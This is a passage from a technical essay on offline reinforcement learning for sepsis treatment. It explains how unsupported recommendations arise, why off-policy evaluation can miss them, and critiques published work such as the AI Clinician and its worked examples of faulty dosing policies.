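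Shi and colleagues measure coverage by $C^*$, the largest ratio between how often the best policy and the clinicians reach the same state and action. For patients who start with low blood pressure, $C^*$ is 2, because clinicians gave dose 1 to half of them. The uniform coverage constant for the same records is infinite. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, their second algorithm needs a number of transitions of the order of

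$$\frac{H^4SC^*}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H^5SC^*}{\varepsilon}$$

where $S$ is the number of states. With 20 decisions, 100 states, $C^*=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this is about 26 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms, or 100,000 times as many transitions as in the sepsis data. The formula allows for a reward at every decision and the least favourable disease, so real problems may need far fewer. It still gives no assurance for datasets of the size hospitals have.

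### What the guarantees assume

The proofs assume that the recorded state and action determine the probability of each outcome, so they do not hold if the records are confounded. A count-based penalty does not protect against confounding. With 10,000 patients, the penalty in the example would be only 0.01, even if confounding had shifted the estimated death rate by 20 percentage points.

Shi and colleagues also assume a finite list of states and independent patients treated under one fixed policy. Jin and colleagues allow clinicians to change their practice over time. For their detailed results on continuous states, they assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, or a more flexible equivalent. Their penalty for the linear case is

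$$\Gamma(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda=\lambda I+\sum_i\phi(s_i,a_i)\,\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is the list of features, $\beta$ sets the scale and $\lambda$ is a small stabilising constant. The penalty is large for combinations of features that the records seldom contain. With a separate feature for each state and action, it reduces to $\beta/\sqrt{n+\lambda}$.

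This penalty can fail badly if the linear assumption is wrong. If we fit a straight line to doses 0 and 1 in shock, with $\beta=1$ and no stabilising constant, the penalty on dose 2 is 0.30. The lower limit for dose 2 is then −0.30, which is higher than the −0.40 for dose 1, so the policy recommends dose 2. Choosing $\beta$ above 1.5 prevents this. But with 100 times as many records of doses 0 and 1, $\beta$ would have to exceed 15, because the extra records shrink the penalty on dose 2 even though nobody has received it. The penalty accounts for uncertainty about the slope of the line but not about whether the effect is linear.

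### Disagreement among models

With neural networks, a common substitute for counts is an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same records from different random starting weights. If the networks disagree about a dose's value, the program treats that value as uncertain. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, rank actions by the average of the networks' Q-values minus their standard deviation.

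The penalty can also be too small because the models make similar errors. If we fit many straight lines to resampled records of patients in shock, their values for dose 2 have a standard deviation of only about 0.14, although their average is 0.55 too high. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves dose 2 at −0.14, still the best of the three. An ensemble of regression trees does no better, because every tree puts dose 2 in the same group as dose 1. Predictions from networks with different starting weights may vary more where there is no data, but nothing ensures that they vary enough.

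Ghasemipour and colleagues found that a popular way of training ensembles can even turn the penalty into a bonus. Many programs subtract the penalty from the Bellman targets and train all the networks on these shared targets. The regression then carries the penalties to other states and actions, sometimes with a negative weight. In the straight-line fit, for example, if we replace the values of doses 0 and 1 in shock with their lower limits, −0.82 and −0.40, the line rises more steeply and reaches +0.02 at dose 2, above the original 0.

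They checked this with linear models on small sets of random data. In 221 of 1,000 simulated runs, shared targets produced a bonus instead of a penalty. They also proved that this cannot happen, at least for very wide networks, if each network computes its own targets and the program applies the penalty afterwards. Their method, which does this, clearly outperformed earlier methods on difficult maze tasks. Approximations that save computation by not training fully separate networks did not match it. These results are good evidence that ensembles can help and that independence matters, but weaker evidence about unseen doses. Independent training guarantees only that the penalty is never negative, so the penalty may still be smaller than the error.

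### Penalising a learned model of the patient

Another approach first learns a model of how patients move between states, then uses it to compute Q-values and subtracts a penalty where the model's predictions are uncertain. Lee and colleagues used a pessimistic model of this kind in their diuretic study. In a small table, this approach gives the same results as the example above, because averaging the recorded targets is the same calculation as averaging over the recorded next states.

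A model of the patient is easier to check than a Q-value, because we can compare its predicted blood pressure with the next recorded measurement. We can do this only for treatments that patients received. For dose 2, the model would have to extrapolate the patient's response, and several models could be wrong in the same way. Shi and colleagues note that storing a model may need more memory than learning the Q-values directly.

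### Distance to the nearest records

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, uses distance instead of disagreement. His February 2026 preprint adds a penalty to implicit Q-learning and calls the approach *geometric pessimism*. For each recorded state and action, the program finds the average distance $\tilde U$ to the ten nearest records and changes the reward to

$$r_{\text{geo}}=r-\lambda(s,a)\max\{0,U(s,a)\},\qquad U(s,a)=\frac{\tilde U(s,a)-\tau}{\sigma}$$

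The threshold $\tau$ exempts the 30 percent of records with the closest neighbours from the penalty. The scale $\sigma$ measures the typical spread of the distances, and the weight $\lambda(s,a)$ is larger for more isolated records. The program can calculate all the penalties before training, so it does not have to run several networks.

The method comes with a proof that a large enough penalty per unit of distance keeps every estimate below the true value, provided that neither the true nor the learned values can change faster than a known rate. But we cannot learn from records of doses 0 and 1 how sharply survival falls between doses 1 and 2. The proof also assumes a penalty for every state and action, whereas the program calculates penalties only for recorded ones. The program lowers the rewards of isolated patients, whichever dose they received, and relies on implicit Q-learning to keep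 unseen actions out of the targets.

Wanjari tested the method on three simulated robots, using records from partly trained programs. The scores below are averages of five runs, with standard deviations.

| Robot | CQL | Implicit Q-learning | With geometric penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 45.4 ± 0.8 | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 42.5 ± 3.0 |
| Hopper | 82.6 ± 21.1 | 80.1 ± 21.8 | 98.9 ± 5.3 |
| Walker2d | 78.3 ± 18.9 | 80.2 ± 17.9 | 82.1 ± 13.4 |

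The headline gain of more than 18 points comes from Hopper, and with five runs it is slightly under two standard errors. The smaller spread between runs is encouraging because a hospital would get only one trained policy. The penalty made little difference on the other two robots.

### Agreement with clinicians in the sepsis records

Wanjari also trained both versions on sepsis records from MIMIC-III, with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

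| Measure | Implicit Q-learning | With geometric penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians, all decisions | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement in the last few decisions | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Learned value of the policy's choice minus the clinician's | −0.017 | +0.014 |

The preprint's abstract reports the higher agreement near the end of the stay but not the lower agreement overall. Wanjari considers the final decisions critical because clinicians are then preparing a patient for discharge or responding to a crisis. This is plausible, but the figure includes patients who died, and matching a dying patient's last treatments does not show that those treatments were right.

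Agreement has some value as a check, because a policy that often recommended strange doses would score badly. When the policy recommends what the clinician gave, the treatment has at least one precedent, and the record shows what happened next. But any benefit or new harm relative to current practice has to come from the 36 percent of decisions where the policy disagrees with the clinician. As in the ECMO study, the agreement rate does not measure how many of those recommendations were unseen actions.

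Wanjari concludes that the method improves on clinicians' treatment because its policy has a higher learned value. He does not estimate how many patients would survive under that policy, and the program's own Q-values cannot be used to work that out. In the small example, plain fitted Q-iteration gives a value of 0 to the treatment it selects in shock and an average of −0.35 to the clinicians' choices. By this measure it improves on the clinicians by 0.35, but the death rate in shock rises from 35 to 55 percent.

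## Why tests on old records can miss the error

Before anyone uses a learned policy, researchers use records of patients whose clinicians were not following it to estimate how well it would do. This is called off-policy evaluation, and it can miss a recommendation based on a guess. The faulty policy from the small hospital example gives dose 0 for low blood pressure and dose 2 in shock. The two main evaluation methods both predict that nobody would die under this policy, but the true death rate is 33 percent.

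### Reweighting patients and refitting values

*Importance sampling* uses the outcomes of patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. Patient $j$ receives the weight

$$w_j=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\hat\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where the product runs over all of the patient's decisions. The numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received, and the denominator is the estimated probability that clinicians would choose it. If $G_j$ is the patient's total discounted reward and there are $m$ patients, the ordinary and weighted estimates of the policy's value are

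$$\hat v_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_j w_j G_j,\qquad \hat v_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_j w_j G_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

On the sepsis data, the ordinary estimates of Gottesman and colleagues fell many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Dividing by the total weight keeps the estimate within the range of observed rewards but introduces some bias. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, accept this bias because the weighted estimate is more stable and the bias disappears as records accumulate. However, whether the bias disappears depends on the records covering what the policy does.

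Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) repeats the regressions of fitted Q-iteration for a policy that stays fixed. The target uses the action the policy would take next, where fitted Q-iteration uses the maximum:

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s'_i)\,\hat Q_{N-1}(s'_i,a'),\qquad \hat v_{\text{FQE}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_j\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_{j,1})\,\hat Q(s_{j,1},a)$$

Here $s_{j,1}$ is the first state of patient $j$. FQE can learn from every transition, including those of patients whose later treatment departed from the policy. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) therefore describes it as more stable than reweighting when a policy differs a lot from what clinicians did. That is true, but the further the policy moves from the records, the more its score depends on values the regression has extrapolated, so the score can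 be stable and still be consistently wrong.

### Two perfect scores for a bad policy

In the example, 100 patients started with low blood pressure; 50 received dose 0 and 50 received dose 1. Of the 50 who received dose 0, 30 went into shock. The policy would then give those 30 patients dose 2, which none of them received, so their weight is zero. The 50 patients who started on dose 1 also have a weight of zero, because the policy starts with dose 0. The remaining 20 patients went home after dose 0 and have a weight of 2 each, because clinicians chose dose 0 half the time. All 20 survived, so weighted importance sampling gives an estimated death rate of 0 percent.

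FQE uses the same unfounded value of 0 for dose 2 in shock as fitted Q-iteration did, so its estimated death rate is also 0 percent. Fitting FQE to a new set of records from the same hospital would produce the same estimate, since nobody in those records received dose 2 either.

The reweighted estimate has another fault. It drops everyone for whom dose 0 failed, so it selects patients by how they responded to the first dose. Gottesman and colleagues saw a similar effect in real sepsis records, where a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressor appeared to outperform all the others they tested, including the clinicians' own. Only patients who had received neither treatment had any weight in that estimate, and they were less ill to begin with.

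A common way to keep more patients is to soften the policy, so that it takes its preferred action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and splits the remaining $\varepsilon$ among the other actions. Tang and Wiens give 0.01 as a typical $\varepsilon$. In the example, this gives the patients in shock a tiny weight, and the estimated death rate rises from zero but stays below 1 percent.

We learn more from the estimates if we repeat them with survival scored as +1 and death as 0. The policy is the same, so its predicted death rate should not change.

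| Evaluation of the faulty policy | Predicted deaths, death scored −1 | Predicted deaths, survival scored +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | 0% | 60% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0% | 0% |
| FQE with a table | 0% | 60% |
| FQE with a straight line | 0% | 0% |
| FQE with a tree | 18% | 18% |
| True value | 33% | 33% |

The estimate jumps from 0 to 60 percent because 60 percent of patients under this policy go into shock and receive dose 2, and two of the methods in effect assume that all of them live or all of them die, depending on what a reward of 0 means. Three methods give the same answer under both rewards but are still wrong, so agreement between the two rewards is little evidence that an estimate is correct.

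The average weight gives a clearer warning. It should be about 1 if the records cover everything the policy does. Here it is 0.4, and the missing 0.6 is the share of patients for whom the policy chooses actions the records don't cover. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight, so its result doesn't show this shortfall. The average is very noisy for long stays, but it is easy to report.

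The same methods work well for the constrained policy, which gives dose 1 in both states. Its weights average 1 if patients who went into shock received the two doses in the usual proportions, and both weighted importance sampling and FQE correctly predict that 10 percent of patients will die. A hospital that compared the predicted death rates would therefore choose the faulty policy, for which the prediction is 0 percent.

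Adding more estimators may not help. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses four together because their weaknesses differ: weighted importance sampling, FQE, a weighted doubly robust estimate that combines the two, and simulated stays in a learned model of the patient. In the example, the doubly robust estimate is also 0 percent with a table, because it corrects FQE using only patients with nonzero weight. In the learned model, the simulated response to dose 2 is made up. Agreement among these methods is good evidence only if they would have made different mistakes.

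### Effective sample size

When a few patients carry most of the weight, the estimate is little better than an anecdote about them. The *effective sample size* expresses this as a number of equally weighted patients:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_j w_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

If all $m$ patients have the same weight, it equals $m$. If one patient has nearly all the weight, it is close to 1.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an extreme case with 500 test patients. The effective sample size was 1.0 for a policy that chose at random, with a single patient carrying about 99 percent of the weight, and 2.1 for a language model's recommendations. It was only 2.46 even for a model fitted to the clinicians' own choices, because small differences in probability multiply over a long stay.

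Short treatments can have the same problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated policies for choosing drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. There were only two decisions per patient, yet the effective sample size was 0.21 percent of 44,894 patients, or about 94.

A low effective sample size is a reason to distrust the estimate, but the estimate can also be badly wrong when the figure is higher. In the example it is 20 out of 100, which is high compared with these studies. None of those 20 patients died, so the usual 95 percent upper limit on the death rate is about 14 percent, less than half the true rate. The warning sign is that all 20 went home after one decision and none was ever in shock, although the policy will send most patients into shock.

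Gottesman and colleagues also found this pattern. The 25 patients who matched their learned policy throughout stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. An estimate from such short stays has little relevance to the long illnesses in which treatment decisions accumulate. Researchers should therefore compare the patients with the most weight in the estimate with the rest of the cohort, at least on severity and length of stay.

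### Choosing among trained policies

A research team may train dozens of policies with different settings and then have to pick one. Tang and Wiens proposed adapting a procedure from ordinary machine learning. The team divides the patients into a training set and a validation set, trains every candidate policy on the first, scores each on the second by off-policy evaluation, and picks the one with the highest score. Tang and Wiens tested this on a simulated sepsis task, where they could also run the policies and see which was best.

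FQE ranked the candidates most accurately of the four evaluation methods Tang and Wiens compared. It also took a lot of computation, because it needs a new series of regressions for every candidate, whereas importance sampling needs only one model of clinicians' choices for all of them. Tang and Wiens suggested using a method that takes less computation to discard the weak candidates, then FQE to choose among the rest.

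Later work confirms part of this advice. Rhee cites a rank correlation of 0.89 between FQE scores and true performance in Tang and Wiens's experiments, compared with less than 0.3 for the Q-values learned in training. In the stroke registry, over about 450 training runs, the learned Q-values were 5 to 131 times as large as the FQE estimates. FQE is clearly better, but a high FQE score can still mislead, as DeepVent's results on digital twins showed. Lee and colleagues wrote in 2025 that offline reinforcement learning still had no standard way to choose settings, and that policies often did well in development but failed in use.

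In the ECMO study, FQE ranked the unconstrained policy first. But Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues fitted FQE to the same training records as the policies, with the same kind of trees. They used the held-out children's records only for starting states.

A policy may score highly on old records because it has found better treatments among those clinicians used, or because it chooses treatments whose values the regression has inflated. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, we would need outcomes for the treatments in question, which the records lack. We can use the records only to find out how much of the score comes from treatments that clinicians gave to similar patients.

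Choosing the candidate policy with the highest score favours overestimates, as taking the maximum over actions does in Q-iteration. The more candidates a team tries, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first because its score is too high. A final estimate on patients not used for training or selection removes this effect when the errors are due to chance. It does not correct an error caused by a gap in the records, because the final patients' records have the same gap.

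### Faults shared by the training and test data

Testing a model on separate patients does not reveal a data-preparation mistake if the test data contain the same mistake. According to Emory University, Shengpu Tang and colleagues found such a mistake throughout a decade of sepsis research (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026).

Sun and Tang (2025) note in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that most sepsis studies follow an established design that divides a stay into four-hour windows. The usual method pairs the patient's measurements in a window with the treatment given in the same window. But the summary of those measurements is complete only at the end of the window, after the treatment has begun. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is low at 8:00, a nurse starts a vasopressor at 9:00, and the pressure is normal from 10:00 until noon. The average pressure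 for the window looks fairly good, so the record shows a vasopressor given to a patient who hardly seemed to need it.

Tang and colleagues found this misalignment in 80 percent of the papers they examined, including their own earlier work. In their analysis, the resulting policies would overtreat or undertreat patients in nearly half of all states. In simulations based on clinical data, a policy learned from misaligned records left mortality unchanged, while one learned from corrected records lowered it by 8 to 10 percent. Emory University does not specify whether that is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. The correction is simply to pair each summary with the treatment in the following window.

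The study found that the fault stays hidden if the test records have the same misalignment. The policy then scores well on a task no clinician faces, choosing a treatment after seeing its early effects. The same error would arise even if clinicians had given every dose to every kind of patient, so the study is not evidence about unseen actions. The two problems can still interact, because misaligned records attach a treatment to the wrong state, which makes a count of similar patients who received it wrong as well.

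Resampling irregular records into equal time windows can do further damage even when the order of events is right. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) trained policies on resampled data and tested them in a grid-navigation task and a diabetes simulator. Resampling made the policies perform significantly worse, and standard off-policy measures could fail to detect the drop. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* concludes that retrospective tests cannot detect this fragility when the test data were resampled the same way, and warns that a falsely good score could lead to a premature clinical trial.

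The learned policy and its evaluation can also share a fault in the reward. Rhee's reward was based mainly on disability three months after the stroke, which depends heavily on how ill the patient was on arrival. With an added penalty for early deterioration, FQE put the learned policy ahead of the physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee then subtracted from the reward the outcome that a model predicted from each patient's condition before treatment, and the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). Even the least common of the six treatments had gone to more than 700 patients, so a treatment missing from the whole dataset cannot explain the result. The finding comes from one author's analysis of one registry, and Rhee presents the subtraction as a stress test, not as a measure of the treatments' true effect.

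### Checks that can expose the gap

The most direct check is to print, beside each recommendation, the number of distinct similar patients who received it. This count can miss problems at later steps. Dose 0 for low blood pressure, for example, has 50 precedents but can lead to an unsupported recommendation at the next step. The report should also give the share of patients who would later reach an unsupported recommendation, which is 60 percent for the faulty policy and zero for the constrained one.

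We can use that share to calculate a lower limit on the faulty policy's value. The policy's value is −0.60 if every unsupported action gets the worst possible value, and 0 if every one gets the best. The records are therefore consistent with any death rate from 0 to 60 percent, before allowing for chance. That range includes the 16 percent of these patients who died under the clinicians' care, so there is no basis for claiming that the policy is an improvement. The constrained policy has no such range, only the ordinary uncertainty from small numbers.

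Most published intervals are not of this kind. Researchers often use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the recorded patients and recalculates the estimate each time. In the example, the faulty policy's estimated death rate is 0 percent in every sample, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* states that its bootstrap intervals hold the fitted models fixed and so omit the uncertainty from retraining them. Retraining would widen an interval, but a table would still return 0 for dose 2 every time.

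An evaluation model is more useful when it differs from the learning model. FQE predicts no deaths when it fits a straight line and 18 percent mortality when it fits a tree, and a disagreement that large should prompt researchers to re-examine shock. Both figures are too low, so even the higher one is not a safe estimate. Fitting the evaluation to different patients also helps, because it removes errors that arose by chance in the training set.

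Researchers can test an evaluation method by applying it to policies they know to be bad. Gottesman and colleagues did this with a popular graph that plots mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses. For their learned policy, mortality was lowest where the doses agreed, which seemed to favour the policy. They then drew the same graph for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody, and got much the same curve for both. For vasopressors, they could not tell the three policies apart.

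Some results are suspicious without any further test. A learned model of the patient gave Gottesman and colleagues' policy an estimated value of about 70, but saving every patient after a stay of average length would be worth only about 51. For that estimate to be right, the policy would have to prevent every death and cut the average stay by about half.

Clinicians can find errors that no score reveals if they see individual patients' records as well as averages. One of the policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill. Those patients nearly always received aggressive treatment and often died, so the program ranked an option with hardly any recorded outcomes above options with bad ones. The recommendation makes little sense to anyone who has treated sepsis, even though it scored well. In the small example, a clinician who followed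 one patient from dose 0 into shock would see that the policy recommended dose 2 and could ask who had ever received it. Reviewers cannot check thousands of decisions, so they should see the unsupported ones and the largest departures from practice first. Their judgement is least reliable when a treatment is unfamiliar but plausible.

### Testing on simulated patients

Researchers can also test a policy on simulated patients, as Yu and colleagues did with their digital twins. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built a simulator from intensive-care records in MIMIC-III. For each patient, they combined simplified equations for the body's response with a neural network that corrects them to fit that patient's measurements. The sepsis version tracks six measurements, accepts continuous doses of three treatments and allows irregular intervals between decisions. Its measures of a policy's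 performance are the SOFA score, in which higher numbers mean worse organ failure, and the share of time that blood lactate stays below a safety limit.

To test offline methods, Wang and colleagues trained a policy for each simulated patient by trial and error, then used it to generate records. The offline programs learned only from these records, drawn from one patient, a cluster of similar patients or the whole population. The table gives the average results on ten test patients after 96 hours. Guarded CQL is CQL with an extra penalty where the data give little support.

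| Method and training records | SOFA score at 96 hours | Time with safe lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that generated the records | 5.16 | 100.0% |
| Deep Q-network, individual | 7.81 | 83.7% |
| Deep Q-network, cluster | 7.74 | 89.1% |
| Deep Q-network, population | 9.34 | 78.8% |
| Guarded CQL, individual | 5.82 | 99.9% |
| Guarded CQL, cluster | 7.00 | 89.7% |
| Guarded CQL, population | 7.06 | 89.6% |

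Guarded CQL scored better than the deep Q-network at every level, and its actions stayed closer to the recorded ones. We would expect both results if unsupported actions were doing the harm. But none of the offline policies matched the policy that generated the records. This comparison is unfair to the population policies, because each patient's records came from a policy that had practised on that patient. That doesn't explain why the individual policies also fell short. Plain CQL behaved less predictably, and did worse with records from similar patients than with records from everyone.

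These averages come from only ten patients, whose scores varied by about a point either way. In a second version of MedGym, for dangerously low blood pressure, individual guarded CQL kept patients above the minimum pressure 86 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the individual policy trained by trial and error. That difference was much smaller than the variation between patients.

A simulator like this is good for finding methods that fail, since we have no reason to trust a program with real patients if it cannot manage simulated ones. It can also show whether an evaluation method would have caught the failure, because we can compare the method's estimate with the simulated result. But the records in this test came from a trained policy, so their gaps differ from those that clinicians leave when they avoid a treatment.

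The simulator's results also depend on the records used to build it. Wang and colleagues had to fit the response to treatment using the doses patients received, so the equations and the network extrapolate for other doses. Even for one patient's recorded treatment, the fit was loose. The model had a normalised squared error of 0.31 on the data used to fit it, and the population model's error was 0.85. If we built a simulator of the small hospital that modelled the effect of dose as a straight line, we could run the faulty policy on a million simulated patients and none who reached shock would die. The result would be precise but contain no more information about dose 2 than the original 220 transitions.

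## What an unsupported recommendation could do to patients

An inflated Q-value can hurt a patient only if a clinician acts on the resulting recommendation, and the clinician may instead refuse or change the recommended dose. In the sepsis and insulin studies below, no patient received a treatment because the program recommended it, so the harms these studies describe are predictions.

### From a wrong value to a wrong dose

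In the small hospital example, the faulty policy makes two bad recommendations, dose 0 for low blood pressure and dose 2 for shock. Suppose clinicians who refuse a recommendation treat the patient as they did in the records.

| Clinicians' response | Deaths among patients who start with low blood pressure |
|---|---|
| Refuse both recommendations | 16% |
| Accept dose 0, refuse dose 2 | 21% |
| Refuse dose 0, accept dose 2 | 24% |
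| Accept both | 33% |

Staff would probably question dose 2, because none of them has ever given it to a patient in shock. They have less reason to question dose 0, which half of the patients with low blood pressure received. But if clinicians reject dose 2 and follow the recommendation to give dose 0, five more patients in every hundred die than under usual care.

The main danger is a wrong dose within the normal range. A nurse or pharmacist is likely to stop an absurd recommendation, such as ten times the normal dose, but a plausible one is harder to catch. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained a program called GLUCOSE to set insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery. Its doses differed most from clinicians' when blood glucose was about 140 mg/dL, the bottom of the recommended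 range. In those cases, clinicians in the main test set gave 5.9 units on average and the program recommended 1.8. Less insulin lowers the risk of dangerously low glucose and more insulin guards against a later rise, so a doctor could defend either dose, and nobody could tell from the number alone if 1.8 units were a mistake.

The recommended dose can also be too high or too low. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can reduce the blood supply to the limbs and gut. Too little of either can leave the organs short of blood.

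### How clinicians respond to advice

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studies how clinicians respond to recommendations from the AI Clinician, the sepsis program that learned its doses from old intensive-care data. Negotiation matters when a program recommends two drugs together, because a clinician can accept one and not the other. If the clinician gives the recommended fluid but not the vasopressor, the patient receives a combination that the program did not recommend and that the clinician might not have chosen without the program's advice. That combination could also be rare in the data.

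A recommendation may affect treatment even when the clinician rejects it. A clinician who rejects a large recommended dose might still give more than she would have given without seeing it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) address this kind of question in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*.

Zhao points out that clinicians who accept, modify, delay or ignore advice create a joint policy with the program, which researchers need to evaluate. They should record how the program presented its advice, how quickly clinicians responded and when they overrode it. Zhao also warns that a plausible explanation is not evidence of how the program reached its answer. A program could list low blood pressure and high lactate as sensible-sounding reasons for dose 2 even though no record shows what dose 2 does.

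US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. There is seldom time for this in an emergency, as the FDA acknowledges in its guidance. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, stay alert to over-reliance and override the system. For a learned treatment policy, the most useful part of the basis for a recommendation would be the number of similar patients who received the recommended dose. If no similar patient had received it, a description of the algorithm would not reveal this.

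### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician in 2018, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, the Boston database, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from a second American database. They described each patient with 48 variables in four-hour steps and grouped the results into 750 states. They used the same 25 dose combinations as Gottesman and colleagues and the same reward, 100 for survival and −100 for death, but a discount factor of 0.99.

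The AI Clinician uses *policy iteration* rather than fitted Q-iteration. Komorowski and colleagues counted how often each action led from one state to another and turned the counts into a table of probabilities. Policy iteration then starts with a random policy, calculates the value of every action under it, switches to the highest-valued action in each state, and repeats until the policy stops changing. This involves no regression, so the program cannot extrapolate from two doses to a third. It can still overvalue an action with few records, because a few lucky outcomes can distort the estimated probabilities. Based on an average stay of about 14 steps, I estimate that the training data contained an average of only about ten transitions for each of the 18,750 combinations of state and action.

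Komorowski and colleagues anticipated this problem and used a support constraint with a low threshold. They restricted the program to actions that clinicians had taken fairly often, and excluded transitions seen fewer than five times.

The AI Clinician was chosen from 500 versions of the model, each built from a different random selection of the Boston data, because it had the best lower confidence limit under weighted importance sampling. On the second database, the median estimated value was 84.5 for its policy and 56.9 for the clinicians' own. Mortality was lowest among patients who had received doses close to the recommended ones. On average, the program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients in the second database were on vasopressors 17 percent of the time, and following the recommendations would have raised this to 30 percent.

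The estimated benefit is hard to believe. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 14 decisions, saving every patient would give a value of about 87. A rise from 56.9 to 84.5 would then mean that deaths fell from about 17 percent to between 1 and 2 percent. Without discounting, the fall would be from about 22 to 8 percent. Komorowski and colleagues themselves note that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had all failed.

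Their results also depended on how they modelled the clinicians. They evaluated a fixed policy 500 times, each time with a different estimate of the clinicians' behaviour. The policy's lower confidence limit was above the clinicians' upper limit in 66.4 percent of these tests, so its advantage was not clear in about a third of them.

### The dispute with Jeter and colleagues

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged the claim soon afterwards in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They questioned the program's safety, the fit of its model and the method of evaluation.

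The developers answered in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They reported that clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5 percent of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and concluded that the program does not suggest decisions that were almost never taken. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third, clinicians chose the recommended action 5 percent of the time or less. An average state has about 260 transitions, so 5 percent is only about 13 records.

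To check how well the table of probabilities fitted the data, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million stays. The model predicted a mortality of 22.47 percent, and the true figure was 22.5 percent. However, the simulated patients received the clinicians' usual treatment, so the result depends mostly on common actions, and a mistake about a rare one would barely change it.

Jeter and colleagues, like Gottesman and colleagues, found that a policy of never giving either drug usually scored higher than the clinicians. According to the reply, this was because the patients whose treatment matched such a policy were healthier, and the AI Clinician cannot have benefited from the same bias because it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave. That answers one version of the objection, but patients whose treatment matched a policy with more vasopressor may also differ from the rest.

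The developers had the stronger argument on two points. Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the results with a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, so their attempt is weak evidence about whether the original results can be reproduced. They also illustrated their case with a single patient, whose blood pressure stayed very low for more than ten hours while clinicians hardly changed the vasopressor. The developers suspected that something outside the data explained this unusual care.

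They also wrote that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to recommend drug doses directly to patients, and described their work as a proof of concept. That description is fair, and more modest than the original abstract, which claims to show that the program's treatments are on average reliably better than human clinicians'.

The original paper supports the AI Clinician with a kind of graph that Gottesman and colleagues found looked much the same for random doses and for no treatment. They tested their own policies rather than the AI Clinician, so their result does not show that the AI Clinician's doses are wrong, but it does mean that such a graph cannot show that they are right.

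### One patient's recommended dose

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked at individual patients. They found 15 states in which clinicians had chosen the recommended action at most 1 percent of the time. They also used the model to simulate what would happen to patients under its own policy, then compared these simulations with the medical notes.

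In one of the 15 states, most of the patients' measurements were normal. Clinicians most often gave 30 ml of fluid over four hours, just enough to keep the drip open, and no vasopressor. The program recommended 848 ml of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Clinicians had chosen that combination in six of the 632 training records of this state. Six is enough to pass a threshold of five, but if each of six patients had a 15 percent chance of dying, all six would survive 38 percent of the time.

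One patient in this state was a woman recovering from coronary bypass surgery. About 12 hours into her stay, a scan showed signs of fluid in her lungs. Her clinicians stopped the breathing machine, gave her diuretics to remove fluid and sent her home in good condition five days after the operation. The program would have restarted fluid and vasopressor when she was already getting better. Ji and colleagues judge that this would probably have increased her risk of fluid overload.

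Neither dose is extreme for intensive care. Anyone who knew this woman's condition would probably have refused both, but a tired doctor covering many patients might have overlooked that she was recovering.

In two of the five simulated courses, the model predicted that the patient would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor, and in most of the five she was still on the drug when she left. Clinicians would normally wean her off the drug and watch her before letting her leave. Her simulated blood pressure also hardly changed after the vasopressor, although the drug normally acts within half an hour.

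A second patient died, although the model had predicted survival in every simulation. According to the notes, the patient had pneumonia, chronic lung disease and advanced lung cancer. The model's patient data include vital signs, laboratory results and treatment, but not whether the patient has a tumour.

| Fault | Did it come from thin data? |
|---|---|
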